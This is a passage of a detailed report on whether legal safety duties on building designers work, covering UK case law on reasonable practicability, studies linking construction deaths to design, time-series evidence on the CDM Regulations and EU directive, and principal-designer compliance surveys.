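In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes an exception. Once the prosecution has shown that a defendant failed to meet a duty, the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Section 40 also applies to regulations made under the Act, including regulation 9.

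The effect is that a jury can convict someone while unsure whether they could have done more. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Davies v HSE*, reported in 2003, after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor to death. It upheld section 40 anyway, for reasons that the Court of Appeal summarised in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021):

- people who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept the rules that come with it;
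- the prosecution must still prove that the defendant had a duty and did not meet the safety standard;
- defendants know what they did and why, so they should not find it hard to give evidence about it;
- without section 40, trials would focus on what the inspectors thought should have happened, and in complicated cases only the defendant might have the relevant expertise;
- the defendant did not face prison.

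The point about expertise applies particularly well to designers. An inspector looking at a finished roof cannot easily tell whether the architect considered putting the equipment in the yard, or why the structural engineer rejected a heavier parapet. The architect should know both and has good reason to record them.

*R v Chargot* (2008) tested how much the prosecution must prove first. Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. CMS's *R v Chargot* notes that nobody saw the accident and investigators never established the precise cause. The defendant companies argued that the prosecution should have to identify what they had done wrong.

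The House of Lords disagreed. According to a summary of *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008) by the LCCSA, a solicitors' association, prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant did not achieve the result the Act requires, as long as they give fair notice of the case. But Lord Hope added that the Act does not cover "trivial or fanciful" risks.

A death makes it fairly easy to show that there was a real risk. If nobody has been hurt, prosecutors may need more evidence, as SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008) points out. This limits how much section 40 helps against designers, because an inspector who wants to act before an accident has only a drawing or an unused building as evidence.

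The last of the reasons in *Davies* no longer holds, because Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years in 2008. In the 2021 case, a care-home company and its director faced trial after a resident died from scalding bathwater. Their lawyers argued that nobody should risk prison when a jury has a reasonable doubt. They also pointed out that prosecutors already call experts on what the defendant could have done, and that the Crown must prove its whole case against dangerous drivers. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, mainly because the Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot* when the new sentences already existed. The judges considered themselves bound, so they did not need to answer each argument on its merits.

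### Europe and Australia

The European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in Case C-127/05, arguing that the British standard of reasonable practicability gave employers an excuse that the 1989 directive did not allow. The directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and does not mention reasonable practicability.

Trade unionists had similar objections. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, from the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, opens with two road workers who died when their 9.1-metre lighting tower touched power cables 7.5 metres above the ground. The institute complained that an employer could still argue about foreseeability after an accident like this.

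The Commission lost in 2007. The court held that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault (Casemine, *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*), and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause breached the directive. The case was about employers, but it would have been odd to hold designers to a stricter standard, because the 1992 directive only requires them to "take account of" the principles of prevention.

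Australia has put a version of the test into legislation. Section 18 of its model law defines what is reasonably practicable by listing what to weigh: how likely the risk is, how serious the harm could be, what the person knows or ought to know about the risk and ways of dealing with it, and whether those ways are available and suitable. The last factor is cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". A designer can use this as a checklist, but it contains no figures. The model law also leaves the burden of proof with the prosecution, so a legislature can adopt the British standard without Britain's section 40.

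### Is the standard too vague?

The main objection to "reasonably practicable", which the Robens committee anticipated, is that designers cannot predict what a court will decide. They may respond by doing too little, or by spending money on precautions that protect only themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), in the interim report of the Fingleton review, found that uncertainty about the phrase encouraged risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions, which added cost and delay. The reversed burden of proof probably makes this worse. Nuclear power is an extreme case, because its accidents can be far more severe than those an architect has to consider when choosing a roof edge.

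People usually still reply, as the committee did, that codes and standards supply the detail. HSE uses recognised good practice as its baseline and treats decisions as straightforward where that practice fits the circumstances. For example, an architect can look up how to protect people on a flat roof without calculating anything. *Baker* gives this reply some legal support, because a clear and current official code will often protect those who follow it from liability. The government has done the same for the nuclear industry by publishing nine principles for applying the standard, as Burges Salmon describes in *Unlocking the future*.

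Following a code gives a company less protection if the company knows the code is inadequate. Lord Dyson added in *Baker* that following a code might be no defence if lobbying had weakened it, if it had fallen behind the science, or if everyone in the industry had become resigned to the danger.

Good practice also takes time to develop, and the history of industrial noise is not encouraging. In 1963 a committee under Sir Alan Wilson reported that long exposure could permanently damage hearing. It advised against legislation because too little was known about how much noise was dangerous and to whom. It also worried that firms would think meeting a minimum standard was all they had to do. Research published in 1970 made the 1972 code possible, and many employers then treated meeting its 90-decibel limit as enough, much as the committee had feared. General regulations on noise at work took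 effect only in 1990.

When no good practice exists, the duty still applies, and the designer has to justify the decision from first principles. HSE suggests that cost-benefit analysis can help, but the parapet calculation depended on a figure for the chance of a death, and for something new there may be no reliable figure. The designer also can't point to a code, but can more easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable or, as in *Marshall v Gotham*, that nobody knew how to detect it. For articles used at work, section 6 weakens that excuse by requiring designers to carry out research.

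Machine learning is in this position. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) discusses AI in safety-critical systems such as vehicles and medical devices. It reports limited consensus and little evidence about what counts as good practice for making machine learning safe, despite many standards. Developers will therefore need other ways to show that they were diligent. One that the paper discusses is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can record which risks the developers considered, what they did about them and who was responsible. Under section 40, however, a defendant would also have to persuade the court that no further measure was reasonably practicable, and that is hard when experts disagree about which measures work.

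## How many accidents can be traced to design?

The case for designer duties assumes that design decisions contribute to many accidents. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how many, mostly by reading accident files and asking whether a different design would have helped. Their estimates range from about 10% to about 60%.

The highest estimate, about 60% of fatal construction accidents, is also the hardest to check. It comes from the European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions, a research agency of the European Community, which concluded in 1991 that these accidents arise from decisions "upstream" of the site. According to *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (Behm, Kramer and Messer, 2008), the Foundation reviewed construction deaths and blamed shortcomings in both design and the organisation of the work. The 60% might therefore include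 deaths caused by an impossible deadline, even if the architect's drawings were faultless. Behm's doctoral dissertation, *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries* (2004), noted that it was unclear how the Foundation had arrived at its numbers, so the figure is of little use without knowing what it counted.

### A hundred British accidents

HSE's *Causal factors in construction accidents* (2003) gives far more detail. A team from Loughborough University and UMIST in Manchester, including Alistair Gibb and Roger Haslam, studied 100 accidents that had happened within the previous two months. For each one, they interviewed the injured worker and a supervisor, and inspected the scene if it still existed. A construction specialist and an ergonomist then reviewed the findings.

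For each accident, the team asked what designers could have done to reduce the risk. They judged whether a different design was unlikely to have reduced it, may have reduced it, or was likely to have reduced it, and made a separate judgment for each of four kinds of designer.

| Designer of | Examples | Likely | Maybe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent works | The building itself | 25 | 22 | 47 |
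| Temporary works | Scaffolding, supports for excavations | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Materials | Materials, packaging, delivery methods | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Equipment | Tools, machines, protective equipment | 35 | 25 | 60 |

The totals add up to 178 because more than one designer could have helped prevent the same accident. The researchers also thought that problems with workers or the work team, such as unsafe actions or missing skills, had contributed to 70 of the 100 accidents. Because these causes overlap, the figure of 47 for permanent works does not measure its designers' share of the blame.

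The team thought architects and engineers could have helped mainly by having more of the building assembled elsewhere, to reduce the amount of work on site. That would remove many hazards at once, but it is a different way of building and moves some of the work into a factory, which has its own hazards.

The team used a convenience sample. Most of the accidents came from large contractors who had agreed to take part, and most were fairly minor, because the team had to avoid any that HSE might investigate. The designers were hard to find, and some were surprised to be asked about an accident. Halfway through, the team started to consult other professionals instead. The team acknowledged that linking an individual accident to an off-site decision was usually speculative.

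### How Behm coded a death

Behm worked only from documents. He drew 224 construction deaths at random from the investigation reports that NIOSH had published since 1990, and asked three questions about each:

1. Did the structure fail because of its design, or prevent the contractor from using a temporary safeguard?
2. Would something on an existing list of design suggestions have reduced the risk?
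3. Would a new design suggestion have reduced it?

A single "yes" was enough to link a death to design. Behm linked 88 deaths this way and marked another six as "maybe". He included both groups in the total he reported, which was 94 deaths, or 42%.

One of them happened inside a storage tank 48 feet (about 15 metres) high. A small company had a contract to sandblast and paint the interior, using a scaffold that hung from nylon ropes. The tank had no fixings for a safety line, so a worker climbed a ladder and welded steel brackets to the top of the wall. The ropes were lying on the floor beneath him, and afterwards the owner ran them through his hands and noticed nothing wrong. When the worker pulled on a rope to raise the scaffold, the rope snapped and he fell 40 feet to his death. It had broken at a burn that the welding had probably caused.

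The workers had broken a federal rule about welding near scaffolds that hang from synthetic rope, and Behm accepted this as one cause. But he reasoned that if the tank's designer had included anchor points, nobody would have needed to weld any and the ropes would not have burned. He wrote a new suggestion to include anchor points inside tanks, and coded the death as linked to design. NIOSH's investigators had recommended the same thing, because designers know that such tanks will need a lot of maintenance.

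That is a good argument for anchor points, but the company could also have saved the man's life by moving the ropes before anyone started welding. Under Behm's coding rule, an accident is traced to design if a design change would have helped, even if there was an easier remedy on site.

He did answer "no" when the contractor had ignored a safe design. For example, he did not link design to the collapse of a car repair shop's steel frame, which fell after ironworkers left out bracing rods that the plans required.

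Behm coded every case himself. He argued that a safety professional would be less biased than an architect, who might fear being sued, or a builder, who might want to blame the architect. But safety professionals generally favour prevention through design, and Behm hoped his results would help remove the obstacles to it in the United States. He recommended that future studies use a second coder, and a panel of industry experts to judge whether each measure was feasible.

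### Deaths in Australia

Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues used more than one coder in *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Fatal Injury in Australia* (2008). They searched coroners' records for deaths from work-related injuries between July 2000 and June 2002, except in Queensland. After they removed road and air crashes and medical accidents, 210 deaths across all industries remained.

They counted a death as design-related if some aspect of the equipment or structure had contributed meaningfully and it was "realistic to expect" that someone could have changed it. At least two people coded each death without seeing each other's answers. The coders agreed 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. (Kappa is 0 if coders agree no more often than by chance, and 1 if they always agree.) This is respectable, but trained people using the same definition still disagreed on about one death in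 six.

After discussing their disagreements, the coders classed 77 deaths (37%) as definitely or probably design-related and 29 (14%) as possibly so. They ruled out design as a likely factor in 61 and could not tell in the other 43. In construction, 18 of 41 deaths were definitely or probably design-related.

These figures are mostly about machines. The most common problems were tractors and other vehicles without adequate roll-over protection or seat belts, moving parts without guards, and circuits without a device to cut the power. Driscoll and colleagues say that coroners' records contain too little information to assess the design of buildings properly. The study is therefore better evidence for duties like section 6 of the 1974 Act than for duties on architects.

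### Why the percentages differ

The number of accidents traced to design depends largely on what counts as design. Behm included the drawings and specifications as well as the building, so printing the electricity company's telephone number on the plans counted as a design measure. He linked that suggestion to 16 of the 450 deaths and injuries in his full dataset. Another suggestion was to minimise night work. By far the most common, relevant to 70 of the 151 incidents he linked to design, was to provide holes or attachments for guardrails, scaffolding and safety lines. These protect people only once the contractor fits a rail or a worker clips on. According to *An analysis of construction accidents from a design perspective*, the structure itself had failed or ruled out a safeguard in only 10 of the 224 deaths from NIOSH's files.

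The share of accidents traced to design also depends on how much detail the files contain. Behm's dataset also included 226 cases from state safety inspectors. He linked 41% of the deaths in that group to design but only 22% of the disabling injuries. He could think of no reason why design would matter more in fatal accidents, and concluded that inspectors write more when somebody dies. Gaps in the records also make the Australian study's figure uncertain. It would have been 71% instead of 37% if every "possible" and "unknown" death had turned out to be design-related.

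Coders also have the benefit of hindsight. They know exactly how the accident happened and need to think of only one change that would have stopped it, whereas the designer had to anticipate it among hundreds of other things that might go wrong. NOHSC's *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Injuries in Australia 1997–2002* (2004), the longer government report on Driscoll's project, concedes that one can imagine a design change to prevent "almost any death". The requirement that the change be realistic was meant to limit this, but the coders did not assess what each change would cost or what new risks it might bring.

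A later Australian study shows how much a lenient counting rule can add. Safe Work Australia's *Work-related fatalities associated with unsafe design of machinery, plant and powered tools* (2014) found that design definitely played a part in 12% of the 523 deaths with enough information to classify, and possibly in another 24%. The "possible" group includes deaths that existing technology, such as a reversing camera, might have prevented, even if the technology was not on the market when the manufacturer built the machine. Safe Work Australia acknowledges that some readers may find this unrealistic. It argues that owners could usually add the technology to older machines, but that is a reason to put a duty on the owner.

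Expectations may also affect the results. HSE's *Peer review of analysis of specialist group reports* covers randomly selected accidents that HSE had analysed believing they might show that designers could do more.

### Beal's objection

In a letter to the trade magazine *Building*, the engineer Alasdair Beal criticised the broad definition of design in a report that blamed 35% of site accidents on "unsafe design". The definition included scaffolding, shoring and the propping of excavations, which Beal thought must account for most of the 35%. He concluded that the design of the permanent works could be responsible for no more than 10–15% of accidents.

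Beal is right that a figure that includes scaffolding is weak evidence about architects. But he gives no count to support his own estimate of 10–15%. The HSE team counted temporary works separately and still judged that a different permanent design would probably have reduced the risk in 25 accidents and might have done so in 22 more. Behm's 42% does not depend on counting scaffolding as design either, because his rule applied to the permanent structure and its plans.

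However, both studies examined whether a designer could have helped, while Beal was asking what was to blame. The evidence on blame is closer to his estimate. The structure itself was at fault in 10 of the deaths Behm studied, about 4% of his sample. In a separate analysis of the 30 British accidents with the best information on underlying causes, the HSE study implicates building or engineering designers in only three. The researchers warned that this figure could seriously mislead, because they had been unable to learn much from designers.

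The broader question is more relevant to a legal duty, because an architect can breach regulation 9 without being the main cause of an accident. The CDM Regulations also treat scaffolding as a structure, so its designers have their own duties.

### From a linked death to a prevented one

These percentages are at best an upper bound on the share of accidents that designers could prevent. Even that bound is approximate, because researchers can miss a design problem when the accident file has little detail, and can just as easily use hindsight to blame the design wrongly. A law can prevent a death that a researcher has linked to design only if the designer foresees the danger, the safety measure is cheap enough for the law to require, and the designer complies. Often the contractor must also use what the designer provided.

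Suppose that 42 of every 100 deaths are linked to design. If a new law led designers to adopt the relevant measure in half of those cases, and the measure worked half the time, the law would prevent about 10 deaths. Both 50% rates are invented, but the accident files contain no better figures. The files also leave out people whom good design has already saved, and any whom a well-meant change would have endangered.

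When the British accidents happened, designers had already had duties under the CDM Regulations for several years. The law, as designers were then following it, had therefore failed to prevent these 47 accidents. Comparing them with Behm's 42% from the United States, which had no such law, does not show that the duty achieved nothing, because the British study covered mostly minor accidents, Behm's covered only deaths, and the two used different rules.

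The share of deaths linked to design can also rise while safety improves. NOHSC compared deaths involving machinery and fixed plant in 1989–1992 with those in 2000–2002. The share involving a design problem rose from 54% to 90%, but total deaths fell from about 50 a year to about 10, which implies that design-related deaths fell from roughly 27 a year to 9. Changes in the data may explain part of the drop, but other hazards had probably been brought under control faster, so design accounted for more of the deaths that remained. Measuring a law's effect requires accident rates, which Beal examined in a 2007 paper on the CDM Regulations.

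### Do early decisions lead to better protection?

Helen Lingard and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne studied how construction projects dealt with hazards, rather than starting with accidents. According to The Conversation, they carried out 288 interviews on 23 projects in Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and examined how people had made decisions about components such as roofs, foundations and retaining walls.

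Projects that identified and controlled a larger share of their hazards before construction began also made more use of the top three levels of the hierarchy of controls: elimination, substitution and engineering. This supports the idea that hazards are easier to remove before building starts. The link is partly to be expected, though, because a hazard such as a retaining wall is hard to eliminate once work on it has begun. Careful clients may also both plan early and pay for better controls, so timing may not be the whole cause. The researchers measured the type of control, not the number of injuries.

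They also found that projects used better controls when contractors and specialist subcontractors were central to the early decisions. These people know how a crew will put up a wall or reach a valve. On many projects one firm designs the building and another constructs it, and some specialists join only after the important choices have been made. If the duty falls on the architect alone, the architect may therefore act early enough but still miss hazards that a roofer would have spotted.

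## Did accidents fall after designers were given legal duties?

Construction accident rates fell in most of western Europe after designers acquired legal duties, but in several countries they were already falling, and nobody has shown how much of the later improvement was due to the law. Governments rarely introduce a national law at random, so researchers have to compare the years before and after it, or one country with another. Both methods include the effects of everything else that was changing at the time.

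### The Cochrane review

Cochrane is a research network best known for reviewing medical evidence. Its 2018 review *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers* includes 17 studies, none of them a randomised trial. Nine of the studies, all interrupted time series, examine new or revised safety regulations.

An interrupted time series uses injury rates from several years before a law and several years after it. The researcher fits a line to the earlier years, extends it past the date of the law, and compares it with what happened. An earlier edition of the review, which van der Molen, Lehtola and colleagues published as *Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers* (2012), used an equation of this form:

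rate = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − p)·D + error

Here t is the year, p is the year the law took effect, and D is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The existing trend is b. The initial effect, c, is a sudden rise or fall when the law takes effect, and the sustained effect, d, is the change in the trend's slope from then on. A negative c or d means fewer injuries than if the old trend had continued.

In the 2018 review, the average initial effect was −0.33 standard deviations (95% interval −2.08 to 1.41), and the average sustained effect was −0.03 (−0.30 to 0.24). The standard deviation here measures how much the injury rate varied from year to year before the law. Using this unit lets reviewers combine studies of deaths with studies of minor injuries, but it makes the results hard to picture.

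British figures show how large these effects would be in deaths. In the decade before the CDM Regulations took effect in 1995, the death rate was about 50 per million construction workers, with a standard deviation of about 15. An initial effect of −0.33 standard deviations would mean 5 fewer deaths per million. The 95% interval, roughly the range of average effects that the data do not rule out, runs from 32 fewer deaths per million to 22 more. These studies are therefore compatible with laws that prevent most deaths and with laws that increase them by two-fifths.

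The nine studies also found different initial effects. Cochrane attributes 98% of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance, so an average means little. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality, mainly because other changes could have happened at the same time as each law.

### The four studies of designer duties

Most safety regulations bind contractors, so the average is weak evidence about designers unless some of the studies concern them. In the 2012 edition, four of the seven regulation studies did. One used Beal's figures for British deaths, and three covered Austria, Belgium and Germany, which had introduced national laws under Directive 92/57/EEC. The remaining three studies were about American rules on trenches and fall protection. The table shows van der Molen and colleagues' re-analysis of the four sets of figures. An asterisk marks a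 statistically significant change.

| Country and year of law | Measure | Trend before the law, per year | Step when the law arrived | Change in the yearly trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1995 | Deaths per million workers | −4.5 | +4.2 | +2.8* |
| Austria, 1999 | Injuries per 100 workers | −1.4 | +1.3 | +1.2* |
| Belgium, 1999 | Injuries per 100 workers | −0.5 | +1.1* | −0.1 |
| Germany, 1998 | Injuries per 100 workers | −0.6 | +1.1* | 0.0 |

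At face value, these results count against designer duties. None of the four countries shows a clear improvement, and each has at least one change for the worse. Across all seven studies, the 2012 edition reported a small but statistically significant increase in injuries after new regulations. By 2018, the average no longer showed that increase.

None of these laws dealt only with design. The directive also covers coordination and site conditions, so even a perfect estimate would measure the combined effect of all its requirements.

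### How much depends on the old trend

The Austrian result shows how fragile these estimates are. Austria's rate fell from 11.1 injuries per 100 workers in 1995 to 7.9 in 1996, 7.0 in 1997 and 6.4 in 1998. After the law it fell by about a quarter, from 6.3 in 1999 to 4.7 in 2005. This still counts as a deterioration in the model because it is measured against a continuation of the steep fall of the first four years, which would have left Austria with no construction injuries by about 2003.

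*CDM regulations: 12 years of pain but little gain* (Beal, 2007) reports that British construction deaths averaged 74 per million workers a year in the ten years before the regulations and 45 in the ten years after. That looks like a success until the yearly trend is considered. Deaths had been falling by 4.5 per million each year and then fell more slowly, which makes the regulations look like a failure. However, if the old trend had continued for ten years from 51 per million in 1994/95, the rate would have dropped to about 6 instead of the actual 35 in 2004/05, and no country's building industry is as safe as that.

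Comparing percentages is fairer, since a low rate has less room to fall. British deaths fell by an average of 5.6% a year in the decade before the regulations and 3.9% a year in the decade after, measured from the first year of each decade to the last. This still supports Beal, though less strongly.

The decline in the earlier decade was also uneven. The rate was 86 in 1985 and still 86 in 1989/90, then dropped to 62 in two years, during a recession. Martínez Aires and colleagues note that accident rates generally rise with the volume of work, partly because a boom brings in many new workers. The recession may therefore have made the trend before 1995 look better than it was, and the recovery may have hidden some benefit from the regulations.

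A short series can just as easily make a safety measure look more effective than it was. One of the few successes in the 2012 review was a safety campaign during the construction of the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden. Injuries averaged 4.5 per 100 workers a year in the three years before the campaign and 4.6 in the three years after it started. The model shows a large reduction because the rate had more than doubled just before the campaign began, and the fitted line extended that rise into the years that followed.

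Any benefit from a design duty would also be slow to appear. A contractor can put up guard rails the day a new rule takes effect, but an architect's duty affects only buildings that are still being designed. In 1996 many British crews would have been working from drawings that predated the regulations, and maintenance workers were on roofs of every age. Even if every architect had complied at once, the regulations would have caused almost no drop in accidents in the first year. The benefit would have built up over decades as new buildings replaced old ones.

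The reviewers, Van der Molen and colleagues, had re-analysed a study of an American fall-protection rule by Hester Lipscomb of Duke University, who complained that they had misinterpreted it. Her study placed the improvement three years after the rule was introduced. The reviewers replied that choosing the date after looking at the data invites bias. They are right, but a researcher studying designers could choose a delay in advance, based on the usual time between a drawing and a finished building.

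### Fifteen European countries

Martínez Aires and colleagues compared construction accident rates in the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004. Their figures came from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and covered accidents that kept someone off work for more than three days. The average rate fell by a third, from 9,080 per 100,000 workers in 1995 to 6,069 in 2005.

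They also compared each country's rate in 2005 with its rate when its national law took effect, or in 1995 if the law was older. The rate had fallen in eleven countries, by an average of 28%. The largest falls were in Greece (66%) and Belgium (42%). The rate had risen slightly in Finland and Denmark and by 42% in Sweden, and it had almost doubled in Ireland.

The fall in accidents does not match the timing of the laws very well. More than a third of the ten-year fall in the European average happened between 1995 and 1996. In that year the rate dropped by 12% in Germany, 15% in Belgium and 29% in Austria, before any of the three had introduced its law.

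The figures also reflect how each country counts accidents. In ten of the fifteen countries, accidents are reported mainly to insurers, and all ten had accident rates above 6,400 per 100,000 in 1995. Denmark, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom had universal social security systems instead, and all four had rates below 4,000. British sites may well have been safer than Spanish ones, but the two groups of countries are too clearly separated for safety to be the whole explanation.

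The Netherlands is the clearest case. Its recorded rate rose from 2,346 in 2004 to 5,836 in 2005 because the Dutch authorities changed how they collected the data. Eurostat marked the 2005 figure as a break in the series, and Martínez Aires and colleagues used the 2004 figure instead. This gave the Netherlands an 11.5% improvement since 1995 rather than a 120% deterioration.

Changes in counting also explain some of the bad results. Swedish officials blamed a new method of collecting data for the initial rise in their rate. The Irish authority mentioned changes in recording too, along with a building boom that had brought in inexperienced workers. Irish deaths fell from 113 per million workers in 1999 to 73 in 2004 while the rate of non-fatal injuries rose, according to figures that van der Molen and colleagues list among their excluded studies. This suggests that the rise in reported injuries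 was misleading, because deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than minor injuries and so are usually a better guide to the real trend.

Comparable accident figures do not exist for the years before the directive. Only Austria, Belgium and Germany adopted it late enough to have three years of data from before adoption, the minimum for the Cochrane review. For the other twelve countries, nobody can check whether the accident rate was already falling. Martínez Aires and colleagues concluded that the general trend was positive but that there was no evidence that the directive itself had succeeded.

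### Sweden's second attempt

Sweden changed its rules again in 2009. The European Commission had complained in 2006 that Swedish law did not make clear who should coordinate safety during planning and construction, and the new rules set out those roles. Researchers at Luleå University of Technology examined what happened next in *A Post-Analysis of the Introduction of the EU Directive 92/57/EEC* (2022). They divided construction and civil engineering into twelve trades, because a change in who coordinates design might matter more on large projects with many subcontractors.

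Between 2009 and 2016 the accident rate rose in nine of the twelve. On bridges and tunnels it rose from 4.9 to 24.4 accidents per 1,000 employees, and on railways from 4.0 to 22.6. Clearer roles should have helped most on these large, complicated projects.

Real danger is unlikely to have increased fivefold, and the researchers point to two changes that would have encouraged people to report minor injuries. From December 2011 people could report injuries online instead of on paper, and from April 2012 injured workers received compensation from the first day of absence. From about that time, short absences became more common relative to absences of over two weeks in most of the trades. In demolition, the rate of long absences fell from 10.8 to 4.8 per 1,000 while the total rate rose slightly.

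The reporting changes make the rise in accidents weak evidence against the 2009 rules. The fall in long absences in demolition is not good evidence for them either, because the figures begin in the year the rules changed, so they show no earlier trend. Six of the trades also had only about 2,000 employees or fewer, so a single accident in one of them changes its rate by at least 0.5 per 1,000.

### Britain since 2015

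According to HSE, self-reported injuries among British construction workers fell 19%, from 3,080 per 100,000 in 2015, when the current regulations introduced principal designers, to 2,500 in 2025. These figures come from a survey of workers, so they do not depend on employers reporting injuries.

Crediting the principal designer role with this would be a mistake, because the 2015 regulations reorganised duties that designers had already had for twenty years. The comparison is therefore between two versions of the same law. Equipment, training and the kind of work people do also changed over the decade.

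HSE has also commissioned surveys on the costs and benefits of the regulations. Such surveys can show whether people in the industry think a law is worth the trouble, but they are poor evidence about injuries, because an architect who raises a parapet never learns whether anyone would otherwise have fallen.

### Three explanations

The duty may not work. Designers might comply on paper without changing their drawings, or change details that rarely cause injuries. The British death rate gives this view some support, because it makes a large, quick effect unlikely. If designers could prevent about 40% of deaths and had promptly done so, the rate would have fallen sharply from 50 per million in 1995/96. It was still 47 in 1999/2000, and it rose to 60 the following year.

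The measures themselves seem to work. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies from many industries. They found that engineering controls, in which they include elimination and substitution, reduced injuries more than other approaches did. These controls worked best when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. This is good evidence that measures such as a high parapet reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that a law will get them built.

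Dyreborg and colleagues were more positive about legislation than Cochrane was. They concluded that it helps to prevent accidents, though its effects are smaller than those of engineering controls, and that a small effect across a whole workforce can still prevent many injuries. The team, which included Lipscomb, deliberately used less rigid criteria for time series, asking whether each study's approach made sense in its context. This is a reasonable way to assess slow-acting laws, but it leaves more room for the reviewers' judgement. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) describes the existing reviews as limited and variable in quality, so the disagreement is not surprising.

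A more hopeful explanation is that the duty would work if people carried it out. Van der Molen and colleagues had no information on compliance for any of the regulation studies. They thought it possible that nobody had done anything, or that only good companies, which were already complying, had acted. Van der Molen and Hoving again warned in a later note, *Interventions for preventing injuries in the construction industry* (2019), that introducing regulations alone may not be effective.

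National laws under the directive varied. According to Martínez Aires and colleagues, Italy required coordinators to have 60 or 120 hours of training, while Luxembourg required no particular qualifications. Denmark's original law required coordination only during construction, not during design.

Italy also provides the best evidence that enforcement matters. Around 2000, eight regions set up formal programmes of inspection, training and information to enforce the country's laws under the directive. Ten others did not start until after 2005. In the eight early regions, serious injuries then fell faster than before, by an extra 0.21 per 10,000 weeks worked each year. After adjusting for changes in the late regions, the extra fall was 0.42 a year (95% interval 0.24 to 0.61). The regions chose when to start, and the early ones already had lower injury rates, so they may have differed in other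 ways. The programmes also covered all the duties under the directive, not just those on design. Still, the result suggests that the same law can have quite different effects depending on how the authorities enforce it.

The most convincing of the three explanations is that the data cannot show whether the duties worked. If a designer duty had prevented one death in ten, British deaths would have fallen from 50 per million workers a year to 45. But the 95% margin of error on the step in the British figures is about 13 deaths per million in either direction, and most of the benefit would have arrived too slowly to appear as a step. None of these studies could have distinguished a law that saved several lives per million workers every year from one that achieved nothing.

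This explanation is compatible with either of the others. Poor compliance would make the effect smaller and therefore harder to find. Accident rates can't show whether British designers have done what the regulations ask, so surveys and inspections are needed to find out.

### What would settle it

The ideal study would introduce the duty in some places before others, in random order. Cochrane recommends trials that randomise whole groups, such as companies or regions, to test ways of getting people to follow safety rules. A country without a designer duty could introduce one region by region. Britain already has the duty everywhere, but HSE could test enforcement by choosing design firms at random, reviewing their early drawings and requiring changes where the drawings fell short.

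Deaths are too rare to be a trial's main outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 deaths per million, a trial would need about 30 million worker-years in each group, which the British construction industry would take decades to accumulate. Detecting a 10% fall in injuries from the current self-reported rate would take about 58,000 worker-years in each group. The real number would be higher, because accidents on the same project tend to have common causes.

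Researchers would have to sort buildings by design date rather than accident date. They would also need to keep tracking the buildings once they were in use, since many of the people the duty protects are cleaners and maintenance workers.

Comparing different kinds of accident would also help. Designers have a lot of influence over falls through fragile roofs and very little over cuts from hand tools. If both declined at the same rate, better training or a change in reporting would be the likelier cause. If falls through roofs declined much faster, design would be a better explanation. Researchers could make this comparison with existing records, without waiting for a trial, if the records describe each accident in enough detail.

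Finally, in a good study, researchers would check the drawings to count how many new flat roofs have a permanent barrier at the edge, or how many architects moved the equipment to the ground. If the drawings did not change, designers did not carry out the duty, and better enforcement might help. If injuries stayed the same even though the drawings changed, the duty was aimed at the wrong hazards.

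## Do designers comply, and are they punished when they do not?

British designers do much of what the CDM Regulations require, but often late and not always well, and the courts have hardly ever convicted a designer under the current version. Most of the evidence on compliance is about principal designers, who coordinate safety during the design phase.

### What principal designers do

HSE commissioned three consultants, Mike Webster, Richard Roles and Natasha Perry, to find out how the principal designer role was working. They surveyed 849 people in the industry and gathered information from 20 organisations. According to *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015*, HSE's summary of their 2023 report, principal designers carried out an average of 13 out of 20 listed activities on a project, and their compliance with the regulations was "variable". *HSE's Research Paper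 on the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015*, by the lawyers Desbordes and Moore (2023), notes that they did all 20 on only 14% of projects. The table gives more of the survey's results.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The principal designer liaised with the principal contractor | 89% |
| The principal designer collated the pre-construction information | 88% |
| The principal designer worked with other designers to reduce risks | 69% |
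| The principal designer held design review meetings | 66% |
| The client appointed the principal designer by the concept design stage | 62% |
| The principal designer obtained the details of temporary works designers | 50% |
| The principal designer worked with temporary works designers to reduce risks | 38% |

The scores are highest for collecting and passing on information, lower for activities that could change a design, and lowest for temporary works such as scaffolding. This last gap is serious because HSE's study of 100 accidents found that better design of temporary works could have helped in many of them.

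Actual compliance may be worse. People who volunteer for a survey about safety regulations probably care about them more than most, and some may have been describing their own work. The average of 13 also gives every activity equal weight, so a principal designer could reach it without ever holding a design review, and holding one doesn't prove that anybody changed a drawing.

Clients appointed the principal designer after the concept stage on 27% of projects. By then, an architect may have designed an office that fills the whole plot, leaving no yard for the air-conditioning units.

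Principal designers are most often self-employed people or firms with fewer than ten staff. More of them also had a health and safety role on the project than a design role, which is odd because the regulations reserve the position of principal designer for designers. A safety consultant can easily notice that a roof has a low edge, but may have no authority to make the architect raise it.

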